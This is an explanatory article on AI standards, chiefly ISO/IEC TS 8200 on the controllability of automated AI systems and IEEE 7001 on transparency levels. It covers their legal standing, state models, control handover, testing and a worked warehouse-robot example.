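# AI standards on controllability, transparency and human oversight: ISO/IEC TS 8200, IEEE 7001 and their successors

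## What are these standards, and what force do they have?

A technical standard is a document, approved by a recognised body, that gives rules or characteristics for repeated use. Most standards cover measurable properties, such as the pitch of a screw thread or the voltage at a wall socket. ISO/IEC TS 8200 and IEEE 7001 are attempts to standardise controllability and transparency, two qualities of AI systems that no instrument can measure.

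ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), covers controllability, which is whether a person or other outside agent can intervene in what an AI system is doing. IEEE 7001 covers transparency, roughly whether people can find out why a system did what it did. *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (Winfield, Watson and colleagues, 2022) describes levels of transparency that an assessor can test. A European committee is drafting standards on human oversight and logging to accompany the EU's AI Act.

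Controllability and transparency are soft properties, meaning they have no physical unit and no single agreed measure. The cleanliness of a restaurant kitchen is also a soft property, and two visitors can disagree about it. Food inspectors therefore check things they can observe, such as whether the fridge is below five degrees, whether raw meat is stored under cooked food, and whether there is a basin with soap near the stove. These checks make cleanliness assessable, meaning that an assessor can decide from evidence whether the kitchen has it, or to what degree. But a kitchen can pass every check and still be filthy behind the ovens, so whether an inspector can complete the checklist is a separate question from whether the list captures what people meant by "clean".

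A capability is what an AI model can do, and a propensity is what it tends to do when it has the choice. A cook who knows how to check that chicken is done has the capability, but whether the cook checks at eleven on a Friday night, with thirty orders waiting and no inspector in the building, depends on propensity. An inspector who asks for a demonstration on Tuesday morning learns that the cook can check, but learns little about whether the cook does so on a busy night. Similarly, being able to write working malware is a capability of an AI model, and writing it unasked because that would finish a task faster is a propensity.

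### Who writes them

The members of ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and IEC, the International Electrotechnical Commission, are national standards bodies. TS 8200 was prepared by SC 42, the artificial intelligence subcommittee of JTC 1, the two organisations' joint committee on information technology. Countries hold the votes in such a committee. Under the current procedures, set out in Part 1 of the *Directives* (ISO/IEC, 2026), a document of this type needs a two-thirds majority of the participating national bodies that vote. Abstentions and "no" votes without technical comments are not counted.

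The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association that develops standards through the IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA). The IEEE (2022) record for 7001 lists the roboticist Alan Winfield as chair of the working group and places the project under IEEE's Vehicular Technology Society, in a committee on intelligent transportation systems. This placement fits the standard's title, which uses the term "autonomous systems" rather than "AI models". The published standard lists 21 authors.

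In Europe, AI standards are drafted by JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN, the general standards body, and CENELEC, the electrotechnical one. Unlike SC 42 and the IEEE group, JTC 21 is working to a formal request, M/593, in which the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the AI Act. The work ran late, and in October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures. They asked JTC 21 to form a small drafting group of experts already active in the work to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They wanted the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

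### What "shall" and "should" commit a user to

Part 2 of the *ISO/IEC Directives* (2021) gives fixed meanings to certain verbs used in standards. It reserves "shall" for requirements, defined as objectively verifiable criteria that allow no deviation by anyone who claims conformance. "Should" marks a recommendation, meaning that one course of action is particularly suitable but others remain open. "May" gives permission, and "can" only states that something is possible. A company that ignores every "should" in a standard can therefore still correctly claim conformance.

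Text that sets out provisions of this kind, or the document's scope, is normative. Text that only gives background or helps the reader understand or use the document is informative. For example, the two annexes of TS 8200 are informative, so nobody has to copy the sample test paperwork they contain.

The type of document also matters, and the labels are easy to misread. A full International Standard has the broadest agreement behind it. ISO and IEC publish a technical specification (the "TS" in TS 8200) when they may eventually agree on a full standard but cannot yet, because it lacks the votes, consensus is in doubt, or the subject is still developing. ISO describes such documents as meant for immediate use and for collecting feedback. The label indicates how settled the matter is, but a technical specification may contain requirements just as a full standard may. ISO and IEC even allow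 competing technical specifications on the same subject, as long as none conflicts with an existing International Standard.

A technical report is a weaker kind of document, because the procedures bar it from containing requirements, recommendations or permissions. JTC 21 has one in draft. CEN and CENELEC's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* explains how the other documents fit together and contains no guidance or requirements. ISO's guides give advice but set no requirements.

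IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual* distinguishes standards, which have mandatory requirements and generally use "shall", from recommended practices, which normally use "should", and guides, which suggest alternatives without a clear recommendation. IEEE 7001 is a standard, but nobody has to adopt it, so its mandatory requirements bind only those who say they conform.

It is less clear whether TS 8200 sets requirements or only gives advice. Its introduction describes it as "primarily intended as a guidance" for designing and using AI systems, and the clauses up to 6.1 fit that description. They contain definitions, explanations and recommendations, with "should" and "can" throughout and no "shall" addressed to a developer. But clause 7.2 is titled "Requirements on controllability of AI systems", and that is where one would expect to find whatever a claim of conformity would have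 to meet. If a company said only that it "follows TS 8200", readers couldn't tell whether it meant the requirements or the advice.

Three of the drafting rules in Part 2 affect how standards can treat soft properties. Writers may include only requirements that someone can verify. ISO and IEC also forbid phrases like "sufficiently strong" because they are subjective, and "sufficiently controllable" would be subjective too. Finally, writers should, wherever possible, state what a product must achieve rather than how it must be built. In the rules' example, "The table shall have four wooden legs" is a design requirement, while a performance requirement would give the stability and strength tests that the table has to pass. With soft properties, it is always tempting to write a design requirement, because checking that a stop button exists is much easier than showing that pressing it works in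 time.

The remaining rule is less well known but may matter most. Standards writers must not specify a product's stability, reliability or lifetime if no known test can verify the claim in a reasonably short time, and a manufacturer's guarantee is not a substitute. The rule was presumably written for hardware, but a claim about an AI system's propensities is similar, because it also concerns behavior over many occasions, including ones that no tester sees. If no reasonably quick test exists for a propensity, a committee that follows the rule has to leave it out, however much people care about it.

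### Who checks, and when the law takes notice

A standard does not by itself oblige anyone to follow it, but legislation or a contract can create that obligation by referring to it, as ISO and IEC explain in their drafting rules. For instance, a hospital buying a diagnostic system could require compliance with TS 8200 in the purchase contract, which would then bind the supplier.

Claims of conformity can rest on very different amounts of checking. The maker of a system can declare conformity itself, a customer can examine the system before paying, or an independent certification body can inspect it and issue a certificate. ISO and IEC do not issue certificates themselves. All three kinds of claim would cite the same clauses, so a reader who sees "conforms to" needs to ask who checked the system and what they examined.

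IEEE runs a certification scheme called CertifAIEd. IEEE SA says the programme certifies products, gives credentials to people, and evaluates AI systems for transparency, accountability and the reduction of bias. CertifAIEd has its own criteria, so a certificate that mentions transparency is not a grade under IEEE 7001.

European law offers a stronger incentive. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission has requested and cited in the EU's Official Journal. Citation creates a presumption of conformity, which means that a company following the standard is taken to meet the legal requirements it covers unless someone shows otherwise. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, CEN and CENELEC first publish a standard for the AI Act. The Commission then checks its substance against the Act and cites it in the Journal only if it accurately reflects the law.

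The first AI standard to be cited was EN 18286:2026, on quality management. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced the citation on 19 October 2026. A quality management standard covers how a company organises its work, so this citation creates no presumption that people can oversee or stop a particular system. The deadlines have also moved. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, notes that legislators amended the Act in 2026 and that it will take full effect in 2028.

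These standards have a narrower reach than the attention they receive might suggest. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025) presents them as help in meeting the Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those used for hiring or credit scoring. The Act deals with large general-purpose models in a separate chapter.

Neither TS 8200 nor IEEE 7001 is a harmonised standard, meaning a European standard written at the Commission's request, so a company that follows one of them gains no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. It may gain useful evidence for its technical file, but a regulator is free to find that evidence unconvincing.

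The presumption gives legal weight to the work of private committees, so outsiders have started to ask how those committees work. The EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, raised this with the Commission on 27 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) records a request for the organisations that write the standards to be more open.

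### Where the two documents stand, and who can read them

IEEE authorised the IEEE 7001 project on 7 December 2016, approved the standard on 8 December 2021 and published it on 4 March 2022. ISO/IEC developed TS 8200 faster, going from a proposal dated 11 August 2021 to the draft stage in October 2023 and publication on 10 April 2024. The proposal justified the project on the grounds that some AI techniques, including deep neural networks, are not fully explained, which makes a system's behaviour uncertain, so an outside agent needs a way to intervene.

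Several national and regional bodies have since adopted TS 8200. In Canada, CSA adopted the first edition. Standards New Zealand (2025) sells it as SNZ TS ISO/IEC 8200:2025, and GSO (2025), the standards organisation of the Gulf states, approved its version on 14 October 2025. The Swedish edition from SIS (2024) is marked as an identical adoption. These adoptions make the document easier to buy and to cite in a local contract, but they are not evidence that anyone has applied it to a system or that applying it helped.

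Neither document had a second edition by late 2026. ISO/IEC list TS 8200 as published, with no replacement and no completed review. The timetable for its next review is unsettled, because ISO (2026) told its members in May that "stability dates" would replace periodic reviews from May 2027. The new procedures cap a first edition's stability date at five years, which would mean a decision on TS 8200 by the end of 2029, though ISO has promised separate guidance on the transition. The committee can then confirm, change or withdraw the text. Turning it into a full International Standard would take another two-thirds vote.

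IEEE lists 7001 as active and shows no current project in its working group. IEEE standards last ten years unless revised, so 7001 can remain active until about the end of 2031. It was finished roughly a year before the release of ChatGPT.

IEEE 7001 is free to download through the IEEE GET Program. IEEE SA's *IEEE Introduces New Program for Free Access to AI Ethics and Governance* says that IEEE SA, industry sponsors and government support the program. ISO sells the 34-page TS 8200 for 159 Swiss francs. A free sample includes the full table of contents, the definitions and the general account of controllability, but stops partway through clause 6.1. It omits the requirements in clause 7.2, the controllability levels in 7.3 and the test procedures in clause 9, so an outsider has to buy the document to check a company's claim to have followed it.

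## How does ISO/IEC TS 8200 break controllability into parts that can be checked?

ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (ISO/IEC, 2024), defines controllability as the property of an AI system that lets a controller intervene in how it functions. It takes this definition from the vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 22989 (ISO/IEC, 2022). An assessor can't do much with the definition alone, so TS 8200 treats an AI system as a set of states, such as moving or stopped, and control as seeing the current state and changing it. An assessor can then check, for example, whether a stop instruction works from every state and how many seconds it takes.

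### The definition and its two conditions

ISO/IEC TS 8200 defines a controller as an authorised human or another external agent that performs a control. A night-shift supervisor qualifies, and so does monitoring software, even if it learned its rules through reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and reward. A hacker who gains access to the stop function does not qualify, because nobody authorised the hacker. The term "control" is borrowed from engineering and means monitoring a system's output, comparing it with the expected output, and correcting the system when the two differ. Someone who can only watch the system, or who presses buttons without seeing the result, is therefore not controlling it.

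ISO/IEC TS 8200 states in clause 5.1 that controllability "can be achieved" if a system meets two conditions. First, the system can represent its states to a controller well enough for the controller to control it. Second, it can accept and execute the controller's instructions, and those instructions change its state. A driverless train with a working emergency brake but a dead screen in the control room fails the first condition, because nobody knows when to brake. If the screen works but the brake command never reaches the train, it fails the second.

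Both conditions concern the machine, so under TS 8200 the train is no less controllable if its controller falls asleep. ISO/IEC call controllability a technical prerequisite of human oversight, and a separate document, ISO/IEC 42105, extends TS 8200 to cover that oversight.

The title limits TS 8200 to "automated" systems. ISO/IEC 22989 defines an automated system as one that functions without human intervention under specified conditions, and an autonomous system as one that can modify its own goal or intended domain of use without outside intervention, control or oversight. By these definitions, most of what companies sell as autonomous is only automated. A self-driving taxi, for example, chooses its own route but can't change its goal from carrying passengers to delivering parcels.

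ISO/IEC 25059, *Quality model for AI systems* (2023), comes from the same subcommittee and uses a similar term, "user controllability", for how well and how promptly a user can step in while an AI system is running. It also defines "intervenability" as the degree to which an operator can intervene in time to prevent harm or hazard. Both are matters of degree and both mention time, while the definition in TS 8200 mentions neither. TS 8200's drafters draw a different distinction, saying that ISO/IEC 25059 emphasises the interface through which a controller acts, while TS 8200 focuses more on the functions that make control possible. A stop function that always works but is five menus deep could meet both conditions in clause 5.1 and still give poor user controllability. None of these definitions gives a number of seconds, so a buyer who cares about speed has to specify one.

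### States, safe and unsafe

A state is a stage or phase of a system's operation. The measurements that determine the state usually vary continuously, and designers group their values into a small number of named states. A washing machine's water level and drum speed, for example, can take any value within a range, but the display shows only "filling", "washing", "spinning" or "finished". ISO/IEC TS 8200 describes this as a mapping from a continuous parameter space to a discrete state space.

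Clause 5.2 has four recommendations for designing states, and each of them makes testing easier:

- Every state should mean something to the system's business logic. "Spinning" does, while "motor current between 2.1 and 2.4 amps" probably doesn't.
- A state should last long enough for people to run tests and carry out operations on it.
- Qualified stakeholders should be able to observe it by technical means such as logs, debugging and breakpoints.
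- A defined set of operations should lead into it, so that a tester can produce the state on demand.

The recommendation on observing states is weaker than it may seem, because a log that only the developers can read would satisfy it. A breakpoint, which freezes a program so that a developer can inspect it, would not help a nurse standing beside an infusion pump. Like the other three recommendations, this one is not mandatory.

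A system's states also need to be stable. ISO/IEC TS 8200 defines stability as the degree to which a system's parameters and observable characteristics stay the same over a period, within a tolerance that can depend on business requirements. It describes stability as important for systems that humans control. A person needs a few seconds to read a display and decide what to do, and if the state changes in that time, the decision will be based on outdated information.

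A safe state neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. Every other state is unsafe, and a designer who can't tell whether a state is safe has to class it as unsafe. Because the definition includes what a state leads to, nobody can classify a state from a snapshot. For example, whether a car travelling at 50 km/h is in a safe state depends on what is around the corner.

An out of control state is an unsafe state in which the system cannot listen for feasible control instructions or cannot execute them. ISO/IEC TS 8200 lists reasons including lost communication, limited resources, security, and "system defection", which presumably means a defect. The word "feasible" excludes impossible orders, so a loaded lorry is not out of control just because it can't stop within a metre. The definition doesn't mention a system that could carry out an instruction but doesn't.

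Designers classify whether a state is safe separately from whether the system is operating as specified. ISO/IEC give the example of an AI system that evaluates credit applications, wrongly predicts that an applicant won't repay, and blocks the loan. The system has failed to operate as specified, but it hasn't necessarily entered an unsafe state. A mistaken refusal is surely an unwanted consequence for the applicant, though, and the definition of a safe state doesn't specify whose wishes count.

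ISO/IEC state that the reverse can also happen, but give no example. Suppose the same lender's system scores every application exactly as specified, but the connection that lets staff suspend approvals has failed. Every decision is correct, but the system is out of control and therefore unsafe. Or suppose the specification itself is the problem, because it tells the system to approve anyone below a risk score that the lender chose during an economic boom. When a recession starts, the system keeps approving loans that people can't repay, exactly as specified. An assessor who checked only whether the outputs matched the specification would miss both problems.

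The list of states may also be incomplete. Designers can check it for completeness, but ISO/IEC concede that with deep learning "unidentified states can always exist", because nobody can determine the full range of a model's outputs in advance. Everything else built on the state model therefore covers only the listed states, including a tester's report that the stop function works from every state.

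The rule about uncertain states suggests a partial remedy. A designer can treat any readings that match no listed state as unsafe and have the system stop when they occur. This works if the unlisted state produces unusual readings. But a vision system that confidently mistakes a person for a cardboard box may produce normal readings, so the stop would not be triggered.

### How a system moves between states

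A system can change state because a controller uses an operation provided for that purpose, because defined conditions are met and the system makes the change by itself, or because an outside event such as a power cut forces it. ISO/IEC TS 8200 distinguishes conditions that are sufficient to cause a transition from those that are only necessary for it. For example, closing a washing machine's door is necessary for a wash but doesn't start one. A tester who confuses the two may conclude that a control works after seeing only that the system was ready to respond to it.

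Designers should also identify a target for each transition, which is a limited set of end states that stakeholders would accept, and then verify and validate that the system reaches one of them. For an emergency stop in a car, the target might include "stationary on the hard shoulder" and "stationary in lane with hazard lights on", but not "stationary on a level crossing". Writing the target down beforehand prevents a later argument over whether the stop succeeded.

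ISO/IEC TS 8200 divides a transition into launching and, in some cases, adaptation. During launching, the system starts the internal operations that will take it to the next state. The specification's example is a system that reserves disk space and begins to save a model once training finishes. Launching can be so brief that a log doesn't capture it. The system is unstable during adaptation. A car that speeds up, for example, meets more air resistance and becomes less stable, so it has to adjust its settings until it reaches the new speed. An assessor therefore needs to time a transition until the new state has settled, because almost any system would look fast if timing stopped when it acknowledged the instruction.

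If a transition fails, a configured operation, such as a reset, can return the system to its original state, where it either tries again or remains there. This can take extra time and power.

Even a successful transition can have side effects on the surroundings, some of them permanent. ISO/IEC TS 8200 singles out material processing and manufacturing as areas where designers should consider these effects carefully. Halting a glass furnace, for example, may put the furnace in a safe state, but the glass inside sets. Similarly, stopping a payment system doesn't reverse the transfers it has already made.

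### Keeping the controls outside the AI

Under TS 8200, an external agent controls an AI system. The specification treats a controllable AI system as a "system of systems" with two parts, one that does the AI work and one that provides the controllability. The controlling part counts as external to the AI part even if a customer buys both as one product. Similarly, in a lift, a computer decides which floor to serve next, while a separate mechanical governor triggers the safety brakes if the car descends too fast, whatever the computer has decided.

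This arrangement is attractive when nobody fully understands the AI part, which was the original reason for writing TS 8200. If the stop circuit is fully separate, an engineer can test it thoroughly without knowing anything about the neural network. ISO and IEC's technical report on AI in safety-related equipment includes the same idea. The Indian edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), lists limited test coverage among the problems of verifying such systems, and its remedies include a supervision function that keeps a system's behaviour within safe limits.

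It is less clear how separate the two parts have to be. Clause 6.1 names two ways to achieve controllability. A developer can build facilities specifically for control, or a controller can use ordinary functions that also help with it. For example, the ordinary instruction that sends a delivery robot back to its depot also gets a misbehaving robot out of the way. But the robot's own planning software has to carry out the instruction, so the control depends on the component that may have gone wrong. An assessor who finds only ordinary functions therefore has much weaker grounds for confidence than one who finds a separate stop circuit.

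### Taking over and letting go

A control point is a part of the system's interface where someone can apply a control. It can be a software function, a physical facility such as a switch, or a subsystem that receives signals. A span of control is the subset of control points that serves a specific purpose. For example, stopping a vehicle might need only the brake, while driving it home needs the brake, accelerator and steering. This is probably the easiest part of TS 8200 to check, because an assessor can count control points and match them to purposes.

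A controller engages control by taking over a set of control points, and disengages by releasing them. Engagement may include a confirmation that the controller now has control. A transfer of control from one controller to another consists of an engagement and a disengagement. The transfer itself doesn't apply any control. For example, a safety driver who has just taken the wheel of a self-driving car has completed a transfer but hasn't yet steered. A driver can do badly at either taking over or steering, so an assessor should time the handover and the first useful action separately.

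The controller also has to observe the system. ISO/IEC TS 8200 mentions but does not require calling a function that returns values on demand, receiving signals the system sends, and watching the system's physical behaviour. Control counts as effective if it works as intended, goes through the correct span, and happens when the system can be controlled for the given purpose with acceptable side effects.

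During a handover, the system may not be able to detect whether the person has really taken over, and the person may not know what the system was about to do. Under TS 8200, designers should remove, minimise or mitigate this uncertainty. The worst outcome is probably a gap in which each side acts as if the other is in charge. TS 8200 defines an "atomic operation" as one guaranteed to happen completely or not at all, which suggests a way to avoid the gap. If the handover is atomic, the old controller keeps the control points until the new one has them.

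Cost of control covers the resources spent on performing control, such as time, space, energy and material, and any external effects, such as changes to the environment. The contents list shows one clause on control and another on control transfer, each with a part on estimating cost. The definition of controllability doesn't mention speed, but TS 8200 accounts for it by treating time as a cost.

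The original proposal gave the cost of control transfer a larger role. *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems*, which the British national standards body, BSI, posted for public comment, says this cost "determines effectiveness of controllability realization". On this view, a control that takes too long or interrupts too much would hardly count as a control. The published introduction says only that stakeholders "can consider" the cost. It also softens other phrases. In the proposal, transfer "should be easily executable" within reasonable limits of time, space, energy and complexity, and its effectiveness "needs to be tested". In the published version, transfer "ideally" occurs within such limits, and its effectiveness "can be tested". This may reflect house style rather than a change of mind, because introductions aren't the place for requirements. Still, someone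 who read only the introduction would not learn that control transfers have to be measured.

### Requirements, levels and tests

The contents list of TS 8200 shows roughly how much space each topic gets. The requirements in clause 7.2 start on page 20, the controllability levels in 7.3 on page 21, and clause 8 on page 22. The requirements and levels together therefore take up about two pages, compared with about ten for the characteristics of control in clause 6. That is too little space for many detailed requirements for every industry, though the requirements could still be strict.

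Clause 7.2 has one part on general requirements and another on continuous learning systems, which ISO/IEC 22989 defines as systems that go on training during operation. These systems need separate treatment because, as the Bureau of Indian Standards edition explains, continuous improvement undermines earlier verification and validation as the system's behaviour gradually moves away from what the testers examined. A system that stopped reliably in tests in March may, by June, recognise obstacles differently, spend its time in different states, and need stopping in situations that the tests didn't include.

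The freely available material doesn't include the number or names of the controllability levels. It also doesn't show whether a level describes which controls a system has or how well they work.

Clause 8 starts with general principles, then covers the inception, design and development stages of a system's life. The design part includes architecture, training data, risk management and safety-critical systems. Including training data is surprising, since the controlling part is supposed to be external to the AI. It may be there because a model has to recognise when to ask for help or hand over control, but the heading alone isn't enough to confirm this.

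Clause 9 covers testing, divided into verification and validation. In ordinary engineering usage, verification means checking whether a system meets its specification, and validation means checking whether it suits its intended use. The verification part has separate entries for functional and non-functional testing. A functional test would typically show whether the stop function stops the system, while a non-functional test would show how quickly and reliably it does so and whether it still works under heavy load. The validation part includes an entry on retrospective validation. In pharmaceutical manufacturing, where the term is older, this means judging a process from the records of past production. For an AI system, it would presumably mean studying what happened when people used the controls during real operation.

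The sample documentation in Annex A (for verification) and Annex B (for validation) is optional, so two assessors can report the same tests in different formats, and a customer may find the reports hard to compare.

### A worked example: a warehouse robot

All the numbers in this example are invented. The test procedures in clause 9 are behind the paywall, so the tests described here are examples that an assessor could derive from the definitions.

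A robot carries shelves around a warehouse at up to 1.5 metres per second. It uses a deep learning model to recognise obstacles and plan routes. Fleet software normally controls the robot, and a human supervisor at a console can take over. The designers have defined five states.

| State | What the controller sees | How the robot enters it | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docked | Charging current, speed zero | "Dock" instruction, or battery below 15% | Safe |
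| Travelling | Speed above 0.05 m/s, lift locked | "Go" instruction with a destination | Safe if the route is clear |
| Lifting | Lift motor running, wheels locked | "Lift" instruction | Safe if the load is within limits |
| Held | Speed zero, brakes on, radio working | "Hold" instruction or red button | Safe |
| Cut off | No radio message for 0.5 seconds | Loss of signal | Unsafe |

A battery level below 15% is sufficient to send the robot to its dock. A locked lift is necessary for travelling, but it doesn't set the robot moving. If the readings match none of the five states, the robot treats its state as unsafe and brakes.

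The robot has five control points: the radio "hold" function, a red button on the casing, the speed limit, the steering and the lift. The span for an emergency stop contains the hold function and the red button. The span for driving past an obstruction contains the hold function, the speed limit and the steering.

Suppose a fallen pallet blocks an aisle and the robot asks for help. The alert takes 0.5 seconds to appear on the console. The supervisor needs 9 seconds to notice it and open the camera view, and another second to request control. The fleet software hands over the control points in 0.5 seconds, and the supervisor confirms a second later. The transfer has taken 12 seconds, in which a robot moving at full speed would cover 18 metres. It clearly has to stop first. If the robot needs 0.2 seconds to react and then slows at 1 metre per second squared, its stopping distance is

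0.2 × 1.5 + 1.5² ÷ (2 × 1) = 0.3 + 1.125 ≈ 1.43 metres.

So the designers make the robot enter the held state before any handover. This makes the handover safe but delays work. Each incident takes one minute of the supervisor's time, including 40 seconds to drive the robot around the pallet and 8 seconds to give control back. Two other robots wait behind, so each incident uses three robot-minutes. With 30 incidents in a shift, that comes to 90 robot-minutes and half an hour of the supervisor's time. Braking may also make a tall load sway and drop a box, which nobody can undo.

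Some uncertainty remains after the handover because the camera picture arrives 0.4 seconds late. At full speed, the robot would be 0.6 metres ahead of where the supervisor sees it. The designers therefore limit manual driving to 0.5 metres per second, which reduces the error to 0.2 metres.

An assessor could start with functional tests, such as sending "hold" while the robot is travelling and while it is lifting, pressing the red button in each state, and checking that the console shows the robot's actual state. The assessor would also try to take control of the robot using an unauthorised console, which should fail.

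The non-functional tests take longer. The assessor might send 200 hold instructions at full speed and full load, with a limit of 1.6 metres for each stop. If all 200 succeed, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1.5%, because zero failures in *n* independent trials gives a bound of about 3 ÷ *n*. For a fleet that makes 1,000 stops a day, that is compatible with 15 failures a day. To support a claim of fewer than one failure in 1,000 stops, the assessor would need about 3,000 trials without a failure. The trials would also have to resemble real use, including wet floors and badly stacked shelves.

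Next, the assessor would try to cause an out of control state, using the causes that ISO/IEC TS 8200 lists. A particularly useful test is to fill the planning computer's memory and then send "hold". If the robot stops, the hold function works without the planner, and the controlling part is external to the AI. If the robot keeps driving, the system lacks the separation described in its design documents.

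If the radio link is cut, the robot detects the lost connection after 0.5 seconds and brakes by itself, stopping within about two metres. But it may have stopped in front of a fire exit, and the supervisor can't move it. The red button still works, but it can only stop the robot, which is already stationary. The definition doesn't specify whether a system is out of control when one control point responds and the others don't, so the assessor and the manufacturer have to agree on this before the test.

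The assessor can only sample unidentified states. Plastic film across an aisle, a mirror, or a child-sized mannequin may reveal a situation that the designers didn't list, but even if ten such objects cause no trouble, another might. Six months later, the assessor could return for a retrospective validation and compare logged handover times with the 12 seconds in the design. If the supervisor now looks after forty robots instead of ten, noticing an alert may take 30 seconds instead of 9.

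### What the user has to decide

The imaginary designers in this example set all its limits themselves. The free part of TS 8200 gives no figure for how long a handover may take, how much it may cost or how often a stop may fail. It uses words such as "reasonable" for the limits on transfer, "acceptable" for side effects and "unwanted" for consequences, which someone has to turn into numbers. Clause 7.2 may be more specific, but in two pages it can hardly provide thresholds for every use.

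This vagueness is partly justified. TS 8200 applies to all types of organisation, and no single limit would suit them all. A twelve-second handover is fine for a system that scores loan applications, disruptive for a warehouse robot that stops before handing over control, and too slow for a car on a motorway.

Two companies can follow the same specification and build very different systems. One might allow 2 seconds for a handover and reject any robot that drops a box, while the other allows 30 seconds and treats dropped boxes as a normal expense. Both systems could pass every test. A buyer can prevent some of this variation by putting the figures into the purchase contract, along with the list of states, the span of control for an emergency stop and the number of trials. The timing also matters, because a supplier that measures the robot before setting the limits can choose ones it is certain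 to pass.

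## How does IEEE 7001 turn transparency into levels?

IEEE 7001 defines levels of transparency from 0, for none, to 5, for the most that the drafters thought achievable. A company decides only which level its system needs to reach, whereas under TS 8200 it sets most of its own limits. Each of five groups of people, among them users and accident investigators, has a separate scale, so an assessment produces five results.

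The chair of the working group and twelve colleagues explained the method in *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), while the standard was still a draft. Transparency is hard to measure directly because it isn't a physical property like energy consumption, so they looked at what people can do with the information they get. After a crash, an investigator may be unable to discover anything or may have a detailed timeline, and the recognisable stages in between can serve as thresholds. They chose five levels above zero as a compromise, since more levels would have been finer but harder to tell apart.

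Every threshold is a requirement, and the assessor decides whether the system demonstrably has the required feature. If a level calls for a user manual, for example, the assessor checks whether the robot has one. Security auditors already work in much the same way. In one of the draft's example scenarios, which involves a medical decision system, one assurance task is to verify that patient data are encrypted and that only listed providers can see them.

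A presence check works only if the requirement is precise enough to answer yes or no. In *Mind The Gap*, Schor, Norval and colleagues (2024) showed some of the levels to 22 people who design algorithmic systems. One of them, a software engineer with 30 years' experience, couldn't say whether a system met the requirement for "accessible information", because the requirement doesn't specify who the users are or what they need to know. It is much easier to say whether a system has a data logger, so the presence check is probably more reliable for hardware and records than for anything that has to be "accessible" to somebody.

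### What counts as transparency

Winfield and colleagues cite a survey of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, 73 of which included transparency, more than any other principle. But definitions of transparency differ among the guidelines. In a British research council's principles for robotics, it means that a robot should be obviously a machine. The OECD treats it as a means of understanding and challenging a system's decisions, and an EU expert group combined traceability, explainability and communication. The standard's drafters doubted that anyone would find a universal definition, so they wrote a definition for use within the standard.

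Under the draft's definition, transparency is a "transfer of information" to a stakeholder, and either the system itself or the people who designed it can supply that information. It must be honest and relevant to the causes of something the system did or decided, and its form and level of detail must make sense to the stakeholder who receives it.

The word "transfer" means the information has to reach someone. A company that keeps perfect records but shows them to no one is not transparent under this definition. The information may come from the designers, so a printed manual counts, as do records of the choices they made during development.

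"Honest" excludes information that is false or deceptive. By August 2021 the draft used "truthful" instead, and Schor and colleagues found no significant change between that draft and the published standard in the parts they used. "Truthful" is arguably weaker because it less clearly excludes statements that are true but deceptive. For example, a toy company could tell parents that their child's voice is never stored on the toy, while the toy sends every recording to a server abroad.

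The information must also be relevant to causes. An accurate display of a robot's speed and battery level may not help anyone learn why the robot turned left. The definition doesn't require a full account of the causes, though, so an explanation that gives one cause out of three could qualify.

IEEE 7001 needs more than one scale because its definition requires information to be meaningful to the person receiving it. A document that makes a system transparent to an engineer may be useless to the person sitting next to the system. For example, the billions of numbers inside a neural network are accurate and relevant to the causes of everything it does, but a patient could do nothing with them.

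The drafters define explainability separately, as the extent to which non-experts have access to a system's internal state and decision-making. They treat it as the part of transparency that non-experts can use. A wiring diagram can therefore make a robot more transparent to the person who repairs it without making it more explainable.

IEEE 7001 defines "autonomous system" much more broadly than ISO/IEC 22989 does. The term covers any system that can make its own decisions in response to some input, with more or less human involvement, so loan-scoring software and vacuum cleaners both qualify. The standard also covers the data sets used to train such systems and the process of engineering them, but it excludes the transparency of one system to another.

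### Who needs to know what

The five groups are users, the wider public including bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Winfield sketched them in Robohub's *The infrastructure of life part 2* (2017), about two months after IEEE authorised the project, and they barely changed afterwards. They cover the people who benefit from the standard, so they leave out designers and operators, who apply it.

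Suppose a care robot suddenly reverses in a nursing home corridor and knocks down a visitor. Everyone affected wants to know why, but they need different information.

The resident who uses the robot every day wants to know whether the incident will happen again. The drafters want transparency to build users' confidence and also to calibrate it, so that people rely on a robot about as much as they should. In their examples, a user can ask the robot why it did something, or what it would do if she fell or forgot her medicine, and use the answers to understand how it behaves.

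Bystanders, such as visitors, haven't read a manual or chosen to deal with a robot. For them, the lowest level follows a proposal called the Turing Red Flag law. People should be unlikely to mistake an autonomous system for anything else, and it should identify itself at the start of any interaction. Higher levels add warnings and information about the data the system collects, since its cameras may well record passers-by. The drafters also hoped for panel debates, science cafés and good documentaries, but an assessor can't check for these by inspecting a robot.

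In *Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots*, Heinisch, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2024) had 146 people shop with a robot assistant in a mock hardware store. In one of five conditions, they put up explanatory signs based on this part of IEEE 7001. Throughout the experiment, a hidden human operator chose the robot's lines, a common technique in robot research. An assessor who checked only for the signs would have missed the operator.

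Safety certifiers assess a system before an accident happens. In the nursing home, they would have wanted to know whether anyone had tested the robot's reversing. At the lowest level, they get documents showing how the manufacturer verified and validated the system, including at least a technical specification. At higher levels, they may also get the source code, everything needed to repeat the tests and, for a system that learns, details of the contents and sources of its training data. They need more evidence when the stakes are higher, so a car's autopilot calls for far more than a program that recommends music.

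An accident investigator has to reconstruct the seconds before a collision. For this purpose, the drafters take the flight data recorder as their model and consider an equivalent essential in autonomous systems. Winfield went further in 2017 and argued that operating an autonomous system without one should be illegal.

Lawyers and expert witnesses have to interpret the investigator's findings for a court or an insurer. They also want to know how well the manufacturer is run, for instance whether it has a certified quality management system and whether anyone assessed the robot's ethical risks before it went on sale.

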